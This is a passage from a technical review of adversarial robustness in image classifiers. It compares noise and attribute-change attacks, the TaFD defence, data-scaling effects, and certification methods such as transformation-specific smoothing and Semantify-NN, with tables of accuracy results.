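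The experimenters adjusted the strength of each visible change until the network in the first row scored between 20% and 60%, so its 35.9% reflects their choice and does not measure how far noise training naturally carries over. The noise column averages three kinds of noise, but the starting network had trained on only one of them, so part of the rise from 31.1% comes from learning the other two. The paper gives no separate figure for $\ell_\infty$ noise.

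Robustness to noise seems to conflict only mildly with robustness to visible changes here. Raising the importance of each kind of noise from 1 to 12 increased accuracy under noise from 50.4% to 53.2% and reduced accuracy under visible changes from 53.0% to 49.2%. But these are averages over attacks tested one at a time, so accuracy could be much lower if an image counted as correct only when every attack on it failed.

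### Sending each image to a specialist

Xie and colleagues argue that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to attribute changes conflict too much for one set of parameters to provide both. Their defence, TaFD, gives the network several specialist filters and a small classifier that selects which of them to apply to each image.

TaFD sets its number of specialists by grouping attacks into six families. It uses a Fourier transform to split each attacked image into coarse and fine wave patterns, measures how much energy they carry in brightness and in colour, and puts attacks with similar measurements in the same family. A small classifier learns to recognise the family from the image. At several points in the network, a mask strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the specialist for that family processes the result.

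The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. Mean-AT averages the losses from all the attacks, MNG learns to generate noise for training, and RAMP balances several kinds of bounded noise. The last column averages accuracy over two kinds of noise and five colour attacks.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ noise | Colour filter (ACE) | All seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AT | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
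| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP resists noise best and the colour filter worst. TaFD is the most balanced defence, and it also scores best when each defence is judged by its most damaging attack. It had the highest average in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and in all six when the attacks included small displacements and changes made through a generative model. Since TaFD was trained on every attack in these tests, the results do not show whether its robustness carries over to unseen attacks.

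Choosing a single specialist is a discontinuous step with no useful gradient, so the attacks replace it with a smooth approximation. Xie and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to fool both the small classifier and the main network. It often fooled the small classifier, but accuracy fell no lower than under the standard attack. An attacker could always give the extra goal no weight, so this result shows only that adding the goal made the search less effective. An attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a better check for gradient masking.

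A combined attack would test the design more directly. Colour filters mostly change coarse patterns and pixel noise changes finer ones, so an image with both would show signs of both attack families, but TaFD would still have to choose one specialist. Tramèr and Boneh's hypothetical program that sorted images by their black corners had the same weakness. Xie and colleagues tested every attack separately, so the size of the problem is unknown. On CIFAR-10, TaFD is 93.7% accurate on clean images, 34.4% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 69.6% under the colour filter. Given these figures, its accuracy under a union of the two attacks, where the attacker can use either one on each image, would be between 10.3% and 34.4%. Composing the attacks, so that both change the same image, could reduce accuracy further.

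### More data and larger networks

A network that has seen enough images may need no special training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The six kinds of attack were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, inserted objects, common damage such as blur, and artistic renderings. The paper averaged each network's attack success rate over all six, and a lower rate is better.

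With $n$ training images, the best-fitting line for the success rate in per cent was

$$\text{success rate}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}n$$

so ten times as much data goes with a fall of about three points. But larger networks usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and network size together, ten times as much data was worth only 0.46 points and a tenfold larger network 12.5 points.

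The largest DINOv2 network had the best result, which was better than either formula predicts. After training on 142 million images, it had an attack success rate of 10.3%, compared with 29.8% predicted by the data formula and 20.4% by the joint formula. Two SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of DINOv2's training images, although DINOv2 also differs from the other networks in its training method.

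They then trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, on images with coloured masks. It became robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. So robustness can fail to carry over even between two versions of the same visible change.

These results do not extend to bounded noise. None of the attacks used gradients or limited pixel changes, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. They also applied the attacks one at a time. A network with a low attack success rate for masks and blur may still lose all its accuracy to PGD, as happened to the network Laugros and colleagues trained on common changes.

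### Features and frequencies

Laugros and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training teach networks to use different features. Some features predict the label but change easily under pixel noise, much like the weak features in the simple models. Adversarial training makes a network rely on features that are harder to change, while networks trained in other ways use both. This explains why training on ten common changes gave no protection against PGD. A random rotation or loss of contrast does not systematically shift the weak features towards a wrong label, so training on such changes does not push the network to stop using them. It explains less well why noise training made networks less robust to changes in contrast and translation.

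Sun and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score for the correct label, to find the features the networks relied on. To reduce random variation, they averaged each map over 100 slightly noisy copies of the image. Noise-trained networks relied on relatively few pixels, mostly around the outline of the object. Networks trained on small displacements also relied mainly on outlines, though less cleanly, which fits the good carry-over between these two kinds of robustness. Networks trained on rotation and translation relied on many more pixels, perhaps because the object could be anywhere in the image.

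Sun and colleagues call the trade-off between noise and rotation fundamental. Their Pareto network is evidence against the strongest reading of that claim, since it beat the ordinary network under both attacks, by 51 points under noise and nine under rotation and translation. But no network in their table both matched the best specialist on noise and did well on rotation.

Another explanation is that the changes affect different frequencies. Xie and colleagues found that the perturbations from five attacks formed separate clusters when plotted by frequency but largely overlapped when plotted by pixel change. This fits several results of Laugros and colleagues. If a noise-trained network relies less on fine detail, as suggested earlier, it should cope better with blur and worse with a loss of contrast.

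Frequency can be only part of the explanation, because it accounts less well for translation. Moving an image sideways shifts its wave patterns but, apart from edge effects, doesn't change how much energy each one has, so it would barely affect the measurements that TaFD uses to group attacks. Yet noise training lowered the translation score from 0.89 to 0.81.

TaFD's own results also suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. With one shared pathway, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 26.0%. Separate specialists without frequency masks raised it to 29.4%, and the full method reached 31.9%, so more than half of the gain came from separate parameters. Without the frequency step, accuracy was slightly higher under $\ell_\infty$ noise (15.1% compared with 13.6%) but ten percentage points lower under $\ell_2$ noise.

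### Two kinds of loss surface

For a fixed network, the way the loss varies with the attacker's settings also differs between attacks. The earlier experiments showed that gradient search works well for pixel noise but not for rotation and translation. Training that relies on gradient search may therefore expose the network to strong noise but only weak rotations, and the network will then seem unable to learn robustness to both.

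The spatial attack by Sun and colleagues, which adds small displacements to rotation and translation, has a smoother loss surface, but this did not guarantee better training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on this attack was 83.6% accurate under displacements but only 41.0% accurate under rotation and translation, 16 points below the ordinary network. The attack can adjust two displacement values for every pixel but only six values for the whole image, so it may have caused most errors through displacements and left the network with little training on rotation.

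One can also hold the attacks fixed and plot the loss against the network's parameters. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* uses this second surface to explain why training on one attack undoes robustness to another. Suppose that a network first trains on attack $p$ and then moves its parameters by $\Delta\theta$ to resist attack $q$. To a good approximation for small steps, the average loss under the two attacks does not rise if

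$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

Here $\nabla R_{\text{avg}}$ is the gradient of the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between it and the gradient for attack $q$, and $\lambda$ is the largest upward curvature of the surface. With a gradient of length 0.5, a cosine of 0.4 and a curvature of 4, the parameters can safely move by 0.1. If the attacks conflict more and the cosine falls to 0.1, the safe distance shrinks to 0.025.

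This is a reason to switch attacks often, as CAS and the alternating training of Rowe and colleagues do, because a long run on one attack can move the network past the limit. But the paper infers this drift from the failure of sequential training, and a network that exceeds the limit does not necessarily lose robustness. The small gap between CAS and random choice also suggests that frequent switching matters more than choosing the right attack.

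## Certified guarantees against combined changes

The robust accuracies in the earlier experiments are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer on a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. If attacks leave 64% of images correctly classified and 55% are certified, true robust accuracy on those images is between 55% and 64%. Certified accuracy may be low because the classifier is weak, or only because the proof method is weak.

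Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a grid search cannot prove robustness to rotation, because even a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps. Translation by whole pixels is easier to verify because there are only finitely many shifts to check.

### Taking a vote over brightness

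Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from pixel noise to visible changes.

For brightness, the system shifts each copy by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then gives the label with the most votes. Suppose that $\sigma=0.4$ and 90% of the copies vote "cat". If an attacker first brightens the photograph by $\alpha$, the copies follow the same bell curve, but centred on $\alpha$ instead of zero. The worst case for the defender is that all the "cat" votes came from the darkest 90% of copies, those with a shift below 0.51. After the attack, the share of copies below that cutoff is

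$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\alpha/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At $\alpha=0.4$ the share is 61%, so "cat" still wins. It reaches 50% at $\alpha=0.51$. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement of the votes is worse. In general, if the winning label has at least a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps its majority for every shift with

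$$|\alpha|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Classifying every possible copy is impossible, so TSS classifies 100,000 and calculates a cautious estimate of $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Each certificate therefore carries a small risk of error. It covers only the result of the vote, not the network's individual predictions.

TSS works very well for brightness changes. On ImageNet, with brightness shifts of up to 0.4, it certified 70.0% of images, and the model still classified 70.4% correctly under the strongest attack tried. Clean accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

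The proof does not strictly apply when brightening pushes a pixel past 1, the highest value an image file can store. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.9 by 0.3, the file stores 1.0, and a random darkening of 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the two shifts no longer cancel. The attacks of Hsiung and colleagues clip values in this way, whereas TSS certifies brightness and contrast changes without clipping. Li and colleagues suggest treating the clipping limits as extra parameters, but did not do so in their tests.

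Several changes of this kind can share one vote. If change $i$ has size $\alpha_i$ and its random version has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\alpha_i/\sigma_i)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

so each change uses up part of the same allowance. Contrast needs a correction, because it also rescales any brightness shift that came before it. On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 87.0% of images against brightness changes of up to 40% and 82.4% when contrast could change by 40% as well. With blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, the figure was 58.2%, even though the budget for each change was a quarter or less of its budget in the smaller tests.

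### Why rotation needs a different proof

The brightness proof works because brightness shifts add up exactly, whereas rotations do not. Turning a photograph by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it once by 30 degrees, because each turn interpolates the pixel values again. The randomly rotated copies of an attacked image are therefore not rotated copies of the original, so the votes on one set give no certain information about the votes on the other.

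TSS gets around this by voting over pixel noise. It rotates the photograph to a series of closely spaced angles $\alpha_i$ and takes a separate vote on noisy copies at each. If the correct label has at least a share $p_i$ of the votes at one angle, it also wins for every image within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$. The distance here is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To cover the whole range, every rotated image has to lie close enough to one of the sampled ones:

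$$M=\max_{\alpha}\min_i\|T(x;\alpha)-T(x;\alpha_i)\|_2\;<\;R=\sigma\min_i\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$$

$M$ is hard to find because it involves infinitely many angles. TSS measures the distance at a second, finer set of angles inside each gap. It then uses the contrast between nearby pixels to work out how fast the distance could grow between those finer angles, which gives an upper bound on $M$. The finer angles add little computation because the network never classifies images at those angles. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer ones per gap, calculating the bound took less than two seconds per image. The votes take much longer. Certifying one image against rotations of up to 30 degrees took 141 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 39 minutes on ImageNet.

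TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, whatever the rotation angle, so that no pixel changes suddenly when a corner moves out of view. Because unrotated images then have black corners too, Tramèr and Boneh's hypothetical program could not use them to recognise rotated images.

### Rotation, brightness and noise together

Since the votes already include random pixel noise, any distance left over after covering the gaps between angles can cover noise from an attacker. For rotation followed by a brightness shift of up to $b_0$ and noise of $\ell_2$ length up to $r$, the condition is

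$$R>\sqrt{(M+r)^2+(\sigma b_0/\sigma_b)^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the random brightness shifts. The CIFAR-10 tests used $\sigma=0.05$, $\sigma_b=0.2$, $b_0=0.2$ and $r=0.05$. Suppose that $M$ is also 0.05. Covering rotation alone then takes 84% of the votes at every sampled angle. Adding brightness raises this to 92%, and adding the noise raises it to 99%.

The next table compares the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy with its accuracy under the strongest attack Li and colleagues tried on it. All figures come from 500 test images.

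| Change | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| + brightness, 20% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| + noise, 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| Scaling, 30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| + brightness, 30% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 23.4% | 36.0% |
| + noise, 0.05 | 51.2% | 61.8% | 22.6% | 35.6% |

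The gaps between certified and attacked accuracy are fairly small on CIFAR-10, although the attacks chose the noise with a single gradient step, so a better attack might lower the attacked accuracy. On ImageNet, smoothing for rotation greatly reduced clean accuracy, from 74.4% to 46.2%. An ordinary network kept 37.0% accuracy under the rotation attack, about as much as the certified network. When the attack also included brightness changes and noise, the certified network was clearly better, with 36.4% compared with 14.0%.

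Adding pixel noise to a rotation attack lowers certified accuracy by six points on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, because the votes on ImageNet use more random noise. The attacker's noise of 0.05 equals $\sigma$ in the CIFAR-10 rotation test but is only a tenth of the $\sigma$ of 0.5 used on ImageNet.

### How small the certified noise is

Li and colleagues tested only two compositions with a noise term, rotation with brightness and scaling with brightness, and in both they limited the noise to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.05 over the whole image. Pixel noise at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about 35 times as much. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.05 changes each value by less than a quarter of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Saving a rotated image rounds every value to the nearest step, which typically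 changes the image by slightly more than 0.05 in total, so the certificate at this budget does not strictly cover even this rounding.

The 55.2% for rotation, brightness and noise is therefore not comparable with the 35.3% that Rowe and colleagues measured for their best CIFAR-10 network under composition. Their attacker could use the full 8/255 noise budget and also translate the image, whereas TSS certifies translation only with blur, brightness and contrast.

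The method has little room to cover larger pixel noise. With 10,000 noisy copies at each angle, even a unanimous vote certifies a distance of only about $3\sigma$. Covering noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would need a $\sigma$ of nearly 0.6, more than ten times the value in the rotation test, and would leave no margin for rotation or brightness. On ImageNet, where noise of 4/255 can have a length of 6.1, the required $\sigma$ would be about 2. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 on ImageNet already cut clean accuracy from 46.2% to 32.2% and certified accuracy under rotation from 30.4% to 20.0%.

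### Building the change into the network

Mohapatra and colleagues certify an ordinary network directly, without a vote. Their method, Semantify-NN, puts an extra layer in front of the network that takes the size of the change as its input and produces the altered image. For a pixel $x$, brightness $\epsilon_b$ and contrast $\epsilon_c$, the layer calculates

$$\sigma_0\big((1+\epsilon_c)x+\epsilon_b\big)-\sigma_1\big((1+\epsilon_c)x+\epsilon_b\big),\qquad \sigma_i(z)=\max(z-i,0)$$

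which clips the result to between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.9 with 0.3 of added brightness gives $1.2-0.2=1.0$. Existing verification software for pixel noise can then work on the one or two numbers that describe the change. The software encloses the output of each neuron between two straight lines, carries these bounds through the network, and issues a certificate if the correct label's lowest possible lead over a rival is above zero.

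Treating a colour change as pixel noise gives much weaker certificates, because it ignores that all the pixels change together. For one CIFAR-10 network, the best certificate of that type covered hue shifts of 1.7 degrees on average. The extra layer raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the range into smaller pieces raised it to 58 degrees. A grid search found errors at 87 degrees on average.

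Rotation is again harder to certify, because bounds of this kind that cover a set of images also cover every blend of them, and a blend of the same photograph at very different angles may look like something else. The software therefore has to split the range of angles into tiny pieces, about 40,000 for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Mohapatra and colleagues made this feasible by sharing most of the calculation between neighbouring pieces. The certified angle then averaged 43 degrees for one MNIST network, close to the 48 degrees at which the grid search found errors. For a CIFAR-10 network, however, it averaged only 11 degrees, while the grid search found errors at 31. The team tested each image against one randomly chosen wrong label, which is easier to rule out than every wrong label.

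The grid search fooled an ordinary MNIST network at an average rotation of 51 degrees and a noise-trained version at 46 degrees, so noise training again gave no protection against rotation.

Semantify-NN's best average certified angle for CIFAR-10 is 14.8 degrees, so at most 49% of images can have a certificate for 30 degrees. Li and colleagues compare this with 63.6% for their own method, TSS. The comparison favours TSS partly because they trained their network on rotated and noisy images, while Semantify-NN used ordinary networks that were only 60–70% accurate to begin with.

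Semantify-NN certifies brightness and contrast together, with contrast changes of up to 5%, but its main experiments do not combine pixel noise with any attribute change. The method could in principle certify such combinations, because the noise on each pixel can be one more input to the extra layer. The certificate would then use the $\ell_\infty$ budget directly, without the conversion to $\ell_2$ length that weakens smoothing's guarantees so much. The bounds would be looser, and they are already loose for rotation on CIFAR-10.

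### Smiles and hair colour

Neither method covers a wider smile or a new hair colour, because both need a formula for the change, and these edits have none. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier methods, ApproxLine and GCERT, that certify changes in the latent space of a generative model. The generator replaces the formula, and the proof applies to the images it produces between two settings. Training such a generator requires enough suitable images of the change. The 2026 paper's own method is for classifiers that link images with language. It defines changes by text prompts, so its guarantee depends on how well a prompt captures the change.

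A proof of robustness to a smile slider would cover only the faces that one image editor can generate, not a photograph of the same person smiling or the same edit made by a different editor. If the slider changed the correct label, the proof would be as misleading as the one for the MNIST network described at the start.

TSS's sampling method could in theory certify an attribute editor's slider together with a little pixel noise, because it only requires the image to change continuously as the slider moves. It would collect the classifier's votes at many slider positions and bound how much the image can change between them. For rotation, that bound comes from geometry and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. For an attribute editor, it would have to come from the editor's network, and a safe bound on that network's rate of change is likely to be so large that the method would need an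 impractical number of positions.
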